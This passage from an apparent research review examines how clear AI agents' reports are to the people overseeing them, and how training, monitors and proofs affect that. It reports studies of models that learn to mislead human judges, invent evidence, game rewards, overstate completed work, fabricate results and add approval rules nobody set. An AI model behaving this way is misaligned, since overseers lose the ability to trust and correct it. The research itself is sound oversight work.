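| Related words far apart | "The offer that the shop made to customers in the north ended" | The reader has to remember "offer" until "ended" |
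| Object relative clause without "that" | "the loss the simulation found" | Nothing marks where the clause begins |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "December parcel cost spike" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "Calendar the change" | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The December loss bites" | The reader has to find a meaning that is not literal |

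Models might use these features only because their subject matter requires it. To test this, Clark and colleagues had a translation model turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the content. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the original model could have used it less and still said the same thing.

In all three settings, translation left fewer rare word sequences in almost all the large models' texts. It usually also left fewer nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, and object relative clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" became more common, so the models seem to have been leaving out an optional word. In chats and software sessions, translation also reduced the number of stacked nouns and the distance between related words. The changes were smaller for essays, perhaps because the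 models wrote them without a long conversation first.

Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, including text by people. But the Llama models' text changed very little, so this effect cannot explain the whole difference. Results from three versions of another small model, Olmo, suggest that training is a cause. The changes were smallest for the base version, larger for the version trained to follow instructions, and largest for the version trained to reason.

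Clark and colleagues also compared the models with people, using film subtitles for chats, StackExchange posts for software and highly rated school essays. In the essays, all nine large models used more rare word sequences than the pupils did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Part of that difference may reflect the pupils' age, and the study has no human figures for those two features in the other settings. In conversation, most of the models also used longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

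Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons across seven measures and three settings. The 95 percent intervals did not overlap in eight of the comparisons. Opus 5 also had the highest failure rate in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, so Opus 5.5's plainer grammar is encouraging. The comparison does not show what Anthropic changed.

The improvement may not extend to information gaps. Before the analysis, Clark and colleagues replaced file paths, code and identifiers with a placeholder, which would have removed many labels like "v4b". A model could therefore improve on all seven measures without explaining any of its labels. The researchers also did not test the text on human readers, so they inferred how hard it was to read from earlier research.

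### A length penalty and shorter constructions

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for maths and code, together with limited context windows, rewards models for packing information into fewer tokens. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was

reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

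Here λ is the penalty per token. The model could describe most of the events with either of two correct sentences, one slightly shorter than the other. For example, it could write "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife", and "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong".

The training method compares 16 sentences written for the same event and encourages those that score above the group's average. Suppose all 16 are correct and half are one token shorter. Only length then affects their relative scores. With λ at 0.01, the shorter sentences score 0.005 above the average and the longer ones 0.005 below it. The difference is tiny, but training consistently favours the shorter sentences in such groups.

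In half of the runs, a second penalty, β, discouraged the model from departing from its original behaviour. Clark and colleagues show that training should then settle at a balance where, if the short version saves one token, its odds against the long version are multiplied by e^(λ/β). The table applies this formula, with their β of 0.04, to a model that starts by using each version half the time. Its figures are theoretical end points, not measured results.

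| Penalty per token (λ) | Odds multiplied by | Share of short versions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 92% |

Without the second penalty to balance it, even the smallest length penalty keeps pushing the model toward shorter text until training stops. Consistent with this, in runs with a length penalty but no second penalty, the model left out the optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time in both of the trained constructions that had one, whereas people vary their choice with the context. In runs that also had the second penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually.

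In runs with neither penalty, the final share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random seed. A reward for correctness alone left the wording to chance, much as Sullivan and Koller's theory would suggest.

The preference spread to some constructions that were not in the training. The model became more likely to drop "that" after "sure" and "so". Among four less closely related constructions, only the possessive changed, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only in runs without the second penalty. Another of the four, "all (of) the cookies", had little room to change because the model almost always used the short version before training.

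This experiment concerns grammar, not missing context, because every phrase from the event had to appear word for word in the sentence. The model could not omit a fact or replace one with a label. The phrase "knew the answer was wrong" is also easy to read. Clark and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and it does not show that AI companies train their models this way.

The formal model of the shop owner's report predicts that a higher penalty per word will also lead a writer to use labels. To test this, experimenters would need to run a similar experiment in which a long description comes up several times and the language model can replace it with a short name. They could then see whether the language model defines the name for a reader who needs the definition.

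### Prover-verifier games

A reward can also depend on whether a reader succeeds in using the text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested an early example in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers to school maths problems. Its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate. Training can therefore make text unclear by lengthening it as well as by compressing it.

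Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game with two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles:

- In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

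In each round of the game, the verifier first trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, and the prover then trains against the new verifier. The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses, so that the helpful prover cannot succeed with solutions that merely look right.

In the version that worked best, the reward starts from how far the verifier's score lies above or below the average for that problem. Suppose four solutions by the helpful prover score 3, 0.5, −1.5 and −2 relative to that average. The first gets a reward of 3 if it is correct, and the second gets −0.5 if it is wrong. The other two get −1 each, whether or not they are correct. A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong one that is slightly convincing. A version that put correctness first avoided this but trained less well.

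Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover gave good answers but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, and found no clear evidence that this helped people.

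The model trained with the game wrote more clearly but solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the one rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model find the answer and a second write it up might avoid the loss.

### Translators and listeners

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver to get answers right and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. The translator reached 56.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver and 22.3 percent for a single model trained in a way similar to the original prover-verifier game.

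The last figure may overstate the advantage, because the single model had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations clearer. But the arrangement suits agents well, since an agent finishes its work before the report begins. The second model that edited reports in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues had a similar job, but had not been trained for it.

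In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length and had three listener models each continue it from all three points. The original model earned a point for each of the nine continuations that reached the same answer it had. With this reward alone, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another.

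Adding a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem, because the two aims conflicted. On one set of difficult questions, the model Qwen3-14B scored 31.3 percent before training, 28.4 percent with the listener reward and 28.9 percent with the combined reward. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained it first with the listeners and then separately on the final answers, it scored 33.3 percent. They also report that its reasoning became more readable. This is a second case in which separating correctness from clarity worked better than combining them.

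In both the game and the listener experiment, the readers received the question the writer had to answer. Kirchner and colleagues note that their verifier differed from the prover in ability but not in what it could see. An overseer may be a better judge than the agent and still not know what "v4b" is, so these methods can be adapted to reports only if the reader used in training, like the overseer, lacks the agent's private context.

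According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. A reward based on whether a strong model can follow the text would not discourage such omissions.

### A candidate reward for reports

One way to combine these ideas is

R = T + A − cL

T is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not. A is the share of questions about the work that a reader model answers correctly, given only the requester context and the report. L is the number of words in the report, and c is the penalty per word. None of the experiments above tested this reward, but an example can show how it behaves.

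Suppose the shop owner needs the answers to four questions. Does free delivery pay off in ordinary months? When does it lose money? Why? What would avoid the loss? The agent could write either of these reports:

- "v4b gains 3 percent in ordinary months and loses 2 percent in December." (13 words)
- "Free delivery above 40 euros raises profit by 3 percent, except in December, when heavy parcels cause a 2 percent loss. Suspending the offer in December would avoid it." (29 words)

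The longer report answers all four questions. A strict reader model can't answer any of them from the shorter report because it doesn't define v4b. A more generous reader model guesses that v4b is the free delivery scheme and answers the first two.

| Price per word | Short report, strict reader | Short report, reader that guesses | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 1.71 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

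The clear report scores higher with either reader at the lower length penalty, but it scores lower at the higher penalty if the reader guesses. In general, the longer report scores higher only if c is smaller than the extra share of questions it answers divided by its extra words. That limit is 1/16, or about 0.06, with the strict reader and half that with the reader that guesses. A developer would therefore have to choose the length penalty and the reader together.

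T has no effect on this comparison because both reports describe the same finished work. T matters only if the training also changes how the agent works. The agent could then raise A by choosing work that is easy to explain, such as a crude simulation instead of a careful one. To prevent this, a developer could keep the work fixed and train only the report, as Kim and Lee did with their translator.

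### How a writer could game the reward

A measure that works well on ordinary text may stop working once a model trains on it. Gehrmann (2025) describes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* how researchers once rewarded models for using the same words as a reference text, and the models learned to write text that scored well but was not fluent. Measures of meaning reduced this problem. The reader model agreed with people about reports from agents that had not been trained to pass its test, so developers would have to check this agreement again during training.

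The first weakness of A is that the reader model can guess answers from background knowledge. For example, it may know that heavy parcels are expensive to send and answer the question about December without the report. It is better to drop the questions the reader can already answer than to subtract the score it gets without the report, which would change nothing because the same amount comes off every report on the same work. The agent then gains only by reporting things the reader could not have worked out, which is also what the owner needs. The rule that the reader model must support every answer with a quotation would also make it harder to guess what "v4b" means.

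A writer and reader that train together can develop a private language. Sullivan and Koller mention earlier experiments in which models that trained together on communication games changed the meanings of ordinary words. Keeping the reader fixed prevents it from learning a code, but the writer may still find wording that only models understand. This is a realistic concern. Sullivan and Koller also describe a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues that compresses text until people cannot read it but models still can.

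Using several reader models from different developers should make a private code less likely, since the code would have to work for all of them. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that both the number and the variety of listeners mattered in their experiment. But models may share abilities that people lack, so a developer would still need to test some reports on people.

Over-explanation is the opposite risk. An agent that doesn't know which questions the reader will face may put everything in the report. How strongly the reward encourages this depends on how the developer chooses the questions. If they are drawn at random from 50 facts in the work record, each fact adds an average of 0.02 to A, so a ten-word sentence about it raises the average reward only if the penalty per word is below 0.002. Such a low penalty would produce very long reports, and a higher one could lead the agent to leave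 out the fact the owner needs most. If the developer instead uses four questions that the owner needs answered, each answer adds 0.25 to A, and an agent that can anticipate those questions has good reason to answer them and leave out the rest.

A simpler reward might subtract points for every information gap, but the same expression can be a gap in one report and not in another. The shop owner introduced the term "P2" for heavy parcels, so the agent may use it with this owner but not with someone else. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how a model can miss such a distinction. Training rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for leaving five ingredients, such as garlic, out of its recipes, and the share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to 92 percent. But when the model was asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers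 that included at least one of the five also fell, from 93 to 14 percent.

Agarwal then rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes but including them when it described a chef's. The model ended up including them almost everywhere. The training adjusted only a small part of a small model, so a larger model might learn to tell the two cases apart. Still, a developer who penalises information gaps should check that the agent continues to use the requester's own terms.

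The most serious risk is a report that persuades readers without helping them understand. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both were trained with rewards that imitated human judgement. The question-answering model's rewards came from models trained on people's ratings or preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

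Training barely improved the correctness of the answers, but people approved them more often. Approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points for the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14 for the programs. People accepted 41 percent of the model's wrong answers to the questions before training and 65 percent after training with one of the rewards. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

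The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence or select only what supported its answer. The other model's programs became less readable, and some contained errors that simple tests did not catch. The people judging the answers had the full passage but only three minutes, much like an overseer who could open the work record but has no time to read it. The models are old and small by current standards, but the incentive does not depend on their size, because any model rewarded for approval is also rewarded when the judge approves by mistake.

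Testing readers on questions with known answers protects against false reports better than asking for their approval does. A reader who believes a false report will answer wrongly, which lowers A. This works only if the answers come from the tool outputs, not from the agent's notes or summary. Otherwise, a false claim by the agent is scored as correct, and the reward encourages the agent to repeat it.

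### Cheaper signals

A developer could use some of the same information without full reinforcement learning. The simplest method is to have the agent write several reports and send one that a reader model accepts. Jiang and colleagues tried this, and it made finding a usable report much more likely, as judged by the reader model.

Choosing among samples is also harder to game than reinforcement learning. With 16 samples, any particular report becomes at most 16 times as likely as before, so a strange text that the agent would write once in a million attempts remains rare. Reinforcement learning can make that text the agent's usual output if nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The disadvantage of choosing among samples is that extra reports have to be written and checked every time.

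Training on rewritten reports would avoid that repeated cost. A second model edits the agent's reports, the developer keeps the versions that pass, and the agent learns to imitate them. Because these texts are fixed, Sullivan and Koller's limit on drift applies. The rewrites from Jiang and colleagues' experiment could be a starting point, but more than a third of them still failed. Discarding those would leave mostly the reports that were easy to fix, so the agent might learn little about the difficult ones. It could also learn to write sentences that look like definitions without checking them against the record.

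Raters who see only the requester context would provide the most direct signal. Jiang and colleagues had annotators judge reports under this restriction, but used the judgements only to evaluate the reader model and the rewrites. Collecting enough judgements for training would be expensive. A report typically took 50 to 85 seconds to read, so 10,000 comparisons between two reports would take roughly 280 to 470 hours, plus the time needed to read the conversation beforehand.

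The usual way of collecting preferences, showing a rater two answers side by side, can also hide a difference in clarity between two reports. If one report explains that v4b is free delivery above 40 euros, the rater can then understand the other report too. Different raters should therefore judge the two reports separately, as they did in the blind test of the rewrites. Someone with access to the work record would also have to check the reports for errors.

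| Signal | Use on agents' reports | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Not tested | Clark and colleagues, on single sentences |
| Success of a verifier or listener | Not tested | Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee and Sivakumaran and colleagues, on solutions and reasoning |
| Best of several samples | Jiang and colleagues, to find usable reports | Not tested |
| Rewritten reports | Jiang and colleagues, as an edit before sending | Not tested |
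| Raters with only the requester context | Jiang and colleagues, to evaluate reports | Not tested |

The table covers only the experiments discussed here, and AI companies may have trained on some of these signals without publishing the results. One inexpensive test would be to give Opus 5.5 the four projects that Opus 5 worked on and run the reader model on its reports. If both the failure rate and the amount of difficult grammar fell, the two problems might share a cause in training. If only the grammar improved, developers would need a separate reward for explaining what the reader has not seen.

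## Oversight that relies on agents' reports

Overseers use agents' reports to decide whether to accept the work, what to check and what to request next. An unexplained name in a report can interfere with each of these decisions.

### How unclear reports weaken oversight

An overseer often knows something the agent does not. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes that its profit figures "use clean_v2". The label means that the agent took the unusually high orders in March for a recording error and replaced them with an average of February and April. The owner knows that March was high because the shop tried out free delivery for two weeks. The agent has removed the best evidence on the question it had to answer. The owner would see this at once if the report explained clean_v2, but can't spot the mistake from the label alone.

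*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the reader did catch an error. An agent reported that a project's pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, and the developer replied, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" The agent had added four tasks, so the right number was 10. The developer could notice this without the log because they only had to remember roughly how many tasks there were and recognise what the agent was counting.

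Checking also takes time, so an overseer may approve unclear work on trust. In an invented example, an undetected error would later take up three hours of the overseer's time. If a check takes 15 minutes and always finds the error, it is worth doing only when the chance of an error is above 15/180, or about 8 percent. If a clear report shortens the check to 3 minutes, the threshold falls below 2 percent. An overseer who expects an error in one report out of 20, or 5 percent, would check the clear report and approve the unclear one without checking it.

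Checking an agent's claims can take a while. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted a problem with it. On average, dealing with the problem took 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures include repairs as well as explanations, but not the developer's reading time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a small study in which four software engineers paid less attention to an assistant's output as a task went on.

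Misunderstandings can affect the overseer's feedback. Suppose an agent writes about its simulations, "The second run was unreliable, so I used the first", and the owner thinks it means the two order files they uploaded. If the owner answers "good, always use the first", the agent may save a rule about simulation runs in its memory, though the owner meant the files. A developer who later trains a model on such replies would be rewarding a decision the owner never understood.

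In an exploratory test, Xu and colleagues had a language model act as a supervisor and write the next instruction after reading an agent's reports. They then gave the model one fact about the work. The instruction changed more often, by 19 percentage points, when the reports had not conveyed that fact than when they had. There was less evidence that the new instructions used that fact. No people took part in the test.

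Automated raters can also reward the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues cite a model that learned to predict the output of an agent's tools. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Ordinary shorthand also makes deliberately misleading reports harder to find. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 reports hide something behind an unexplained name. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 46 percent of reports contained at least one information gap. If honest reports have gaps at that rate, an overseer who investigates every report with a gap would have to read about 465 to find the 10. If only 5 percent of honest reports had gaps, the total would be about 60. An unexplained name is therefore a useful warning only if honest agents rarely use one. Even then, it would not help the overseer find misleading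 reports that are written in plain words.

### Why debate, task decomposition and AI review need a judge who understands

Methods of scalable oversight reduce what a person has to check, but the person still has to understand certain statements about the work.

Suppose that in a debate, one AI system argues that free delivery would lose money, and the other replies, "That result depends on clean_v2." The owner can't tell whether this is a serious objection. Unlike a single report, a debate gives the objecting system a reason to explain what clean_v2 did, because it is more likely to win if it does. But if the debate has a length limit, one side could use a few obscure terms and leave the other to use most of its words defining them.

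Task decomposition splits a large question into smaller ones that different people or models can check separately. In the shop owner's case, one checker might look at delivery costs and another at sales. If "ordinary month" means every month except December in one part and every month without a promotion in the other, both parts can be correct while the combined answer is wrong. Each checker sees less of the work than the owner does, so whoever writes each part has to define its terms.

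In AI-assisted review, a model reads the work and points out likely errors. The owner must then decide whether a criticism such as "clean_v2 drops promotional orders" matters. They could accept the model's verdict without understanding it, but someone must first have shown that the model is reliable, usually by testing it on cases that people did understand.

### A test with invented languages

All three methods require an AI system to explain its findings in words that a less capable judge can use. In 2026, researchers tested this ability with invented languages. A strong model studied example translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, the student, then used the summary to translate new phrases. The student represents a person who must rely on a summary of a large body of AI research, and the strong model represents an agent that is not trying to deceive anyone.

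The researchers generated 48 languages from a database of features of real languages. Each had common rules, such as its word order, and some rarer exceptions. The strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5) received 100 translated phrases per language. The main student, the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B, had to translate 40 new phrases exactly. Every model also had a glossary, so the summaries only had to explain the grammar.

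| What Gemma received besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Opus's summary of at most 150 tokens | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

A summary of roughly 100 words helped Gemma about as much as all the examples did, since the difference between 40 and 43 percent is within the margin of error. Gemma did better with both the summary and the examples than with the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages. A summary of the wrong language did not help, and neither did one that Gemma had written itself.

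A model could be good at translating without being good at explaining how. Given all the examples, Sonnet translated 93 percent of the phrases correctly, close to Opus's 99 percent. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would, and Haiku's helped less than 10 would. Opus's summaries probably helped more in part because Opus stated more of the rules and, when it had to leave some out, kept more useful ones.

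The summary's wording also mattered. Opus's summary helped Gemma more than the complete list of rules from which the researchers had generated the language. It also helped more than a list of only the rules Opus had stated, so the advantage came from Opus's phrasing. When Opus was allowed to write much longer summaries, Gemma's accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points, apparently because the same rules were harder to apply in a wordier form.

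Overseers usually have to judge work instead of doing it themselves, so the researchers also asked the students whether translations were correct. Half of the translations broke one grammar rule. Longer summaries did no harm on this task, and Gemma judged 77 percent of the translations correctly. An even weaker student, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with a summary than with only the glossary, but Opus's summary raised its accuracy at judging translations from 51 to 64 percent. This is a modest improvement, since guessing would give 50 percent. If Qwen were equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong translations, it would still accept 36 of every 100 wrong ones.

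When the researchers scrambled the word order in some of the examples, Opus often declined to state a word order. Sonnet still stated one even when half of the examples were wrong, so a reader of its summary would have had no warning of the errors.

In another test, the researchers told Opus what the student believed about one basic rule. When the belief was false, Opus's summary corrected it in 44 of the 48 languages, according to a model that judged the summaries. Opus could evidently use a specific fact about its reader to add an explanation, which fits the theory's prediction that specific information helps more than a general notice. It rarely used such a fact to save space. When the belief was true, it left the rule out in only 2 languages, though repeating a known rule does less harm than omitting an unknown one.

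The results are encouraging for summaries of research, but research is harder to summarise than these languages. The glossary removed the problem of unknown names, which caused many of the failures in agents' reports. The phrases also followed the same few rules, so a short summary could replace them. A hundred experiments may have much less in common, and the most important finding may be the one that doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers could check every translation against a known answer, which new research does not have. A closer test would give people summaries of papers they had not read and ask them to predict the results.

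### Clear reports that misdescribe the work

Sonnet's rule about a scrambled word order was easy to understand but had little support, and agents' reports can have the same fault. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested an extremely simple kind of report. Agents helping simulated customers of a phone company had to end each message with one of four tags to show whether they were still gathering information, were about to act, had done part of the work or had finished.

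GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable tag at least 87 percent of the time before they acted and after they finished, but no more than 12 percent of the time while they were working. In most of these errors, the agent reported a stage it had already left. GPT-6 Astra always chose an acceptable tag during a task, once the researchers had removed some formatting around its tags, but it reported only 48 percent of finished tasks as finished. The tags had fixed meanings, so coined labels and missing definitions cannot explain these errors. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent could report the wrong stage during a task and still complete it successfully.

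Ordinary reports leave more room for error. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding-agent sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Of 339 claims that developers had challenged, they classified 69 percent as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The test results alone would not have revealed the mistake.

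Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents that build and improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of the coding agents' reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an overseer with little time should check claims of success first.

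Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports tended to match the log when the agents followed their plans, but the further the agents departed from their plans, the more the reports resembled the plan instead. A requester may find this distortion hard to notice. The researchers sorted the steps in plans, logs and reports from 2,327 sessions into six types, such as reading and writing, and compared their order. The comparison is coarse, because a typical report made only four claims, and it does not show that the reported results were false.

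However, a requester who has seen the plan would find a report that follows it easier to understand than one about unplanned work. If developers train an agent only to be intelligible, it might therefore learn to describe the work the requester expects, which is a reason to check its reports against the record during training. Clarity and accuracy need not conflict, since the message with requirements that Jiang and colleagues tested improved both.

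Research agents also misreport their results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents work on 15 research papers each. Of the 135 submissions, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from real ones that it credits to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Unexplained labels make a wrongly credited number harder to catch. Suppose the agent labels free delivery above 60 euros "v4a" and free delivery above 40 euros "v4b", then credits v4a's 3 percent gain to v4b. If it writes only that "v4b" gained 3 percent, the owner has no reason to doubt the figure. If it writes that free delivery above 40 euros gained 3 percent, the owner might remember a different figure from last week.

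### Links from decisions to evidence

A reader could check a claim more easily if the report linked it to evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about results differently from claims about actions. "I edited the file" can link to the edit, but "all tests pass" needs a link to the test run that showed it. An interface could flag the claim about tests if the log contains no such run.

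Links help only with what the report mentions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, models that search an agent's work for decisions the user should check and that cite their evidence. One test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the developer later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

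Sun and colleagues propose using a fixed program to group the session into requests, actions and responses, each with a reference to the original text. Seven of the eight models they tried identified the decision better when the session was grouped this way, but the best score was about 0.52 out of 1. The monitors would therefore miss or misdescribe many of the decisions developers cared about.

In this test, the correct answer describes the decision, its effect and the choice the user needs to confirm. An agent could do the same in its report. The shop owner's agent might write, "I replaced the high orders in March with an average, which lowers the expected profit. Should I use the original numbers?" A link to clean_v2 would lead to the same information, but the owner would first need a reason to open it.

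### Rules that agents invent in handoff summaries

After compaction, an agent has to rely on its own summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined summaries that two small open models wrote for this purpose in simulated tasks. On new tasks, 1.2 percent of the first model's summaries and 2.4 percent of the second's contained a made-up restriction, such as a need for approval when none was required. Another error, listing a permission the model did not have, occurred in 0.1 percent of the first model's summaries and 1.3 percent of the second's.

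According to one summary, Ben Mehta had approved a rename, but he had since withdrawn his approval. Working from this summary, the model went ahead with the rename in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about Mehta's approval with filler, the model did not go ahead in any run. The sentence was clear, but the model no longer had the history that would have shown it was out of date.

An invented rule can also mislead an overseer, who may believe an agent's report that it is waiting for approval. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original prompt with a more specific one that explained where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks.

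### Letting a model read the work record

An overseer who cannot follow a report could have a model compare it with the whole record, which already works fairly well. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra their list of common misreports as a guide. On 2,356 claims, it found 87 percent of the false or unsupported ones, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. The same model found only 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

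A detector like this could catch errors that people don't have time to look for. A model with access to the record can also rewrite an unclear report, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Such help is worth using even though it is imperfect.

But a claim can match the record and still describe a bad decision. The profit figures do use clean_v2, but if only the owner knows about the free delivery trial in March, the detector has no basis for flagging the decision. The owner also learns of the detector's findings through a message, which can have information gaps of its own. AI review can replace much of the searching and comparing, but the owner still needs to understand any decision that depends on what only they know.

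### Relying on formal proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that no person has understood. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof. If an AI system writes its proof in a form Lean can read, someone who trusts Lean can accept the result without following the argument.

Overseers who rely on a computer-checked proof still have to know what it proves. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) lists what must match between an author's claim and the checked version, including the objects, the assumptions, the conclusion and the order of expressions such as "every" and "there is". For example, "every customer has a delivery time that suits them" is much easier to satisfy than "there is a delivery time that suits every customer". If a shop owner needs a single time for everyone, a valid proof of the easier statement is of no use. The proof checker Lean cannot detect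 this mistake because it has no access to what the owner wanted.

With a formal proof, a person therefore has to understand only a statement and its definitions instead of a long argument. This may let people use mathematics that they could never have checked themselves. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* does not accept agreement among several AI systems as evidence that it does. Most of what people delegate to agents also has no formal statement to prove, such as a forecast that relies on last year's orders being a good guide to next year's.

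### Asking the agent

Overseers can also ask about whatever they don't understand. The agents that Xu and colleagues studied answered about 94 percent of questions about their own work correctly. An unexplained label has an advantage over an omission, because the reader can see what to ask about.

Overseers who see only an agent's reports can't ask about a problem that the reports don't convey. In one of the recorded cases, an agent was repairing Django, a widely used framework for building websites. It noticed that on some sites, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports did not convey this problem.

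The high score also depends on when the agent is questioned. Xu and colleagues questioned a copy of the agent that still had its context from the work. After compaction, or in a new session that starts from notes, an agent may no longer have the information to explain an old label.

Better reports would make some follow-up questions unnecessary without being longer. When a model with the full context rewrote a selection of the reports at about the same length, a model that read the rewrites could answer 75 percent of the questions, up from 67 percent. Follow-up questions are still useful, but they work best when the overseer already knows from the report which points are doubtful.

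### Learning the agent's vocabulary

Someone who works with the same agent for weeks will learn some of the names it uses, as the pairs in the tangram experiment did. Short labels then save everyone time.

But agents can produce names faster than people learn them. Suh and colleagues describe a 90-minute run that produced 24 hypotheses, 29 findings and 40 experiments. If the agent gave each one a label, the user would face 93 new names, about one per minute of work.

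The objection also fails for outside auditors, regulators, and colleagues who take over a project. They share no history with the agent, much like the people who joined the tangram recordings late. When something has gone wrong, an outsider may be the most important reader, and the regular user may have left or be under investigation.

A shared glossary could help both kinds of reader. The agent would add an entry whenever it first used a label in a report, and each report would link to the entries as they stood at that time. The owner could read "v4b" without stopping for a definition, and an auditor could look it up. A program could check that every label has an entry, but a person or a reader model would have to check that the entries make sense.

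### Legibility in official guidance

Some international guidance now treats being understandable as separate from keeping records. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published research priorities for AI safety, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report lists legibility as one of ten principles, separate from auditability and human oversight. This separation is useful because a developer could make an agent's work auditable by storing every tool call, while the agent's reports remained unclear to the person who has to approve them.

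The contributors also warn that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. The people in charge may struggle to understand these oversight systems, so the contributors call for methods to verify them.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, that messages between agents could gradually become unreadable to people, and that human oversight could become overloaded before anyone can intervene. When the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation controls only its own agents. An investigator might then have a clear final report from one agent but be unable to interpret the other agents' messages it was based on.
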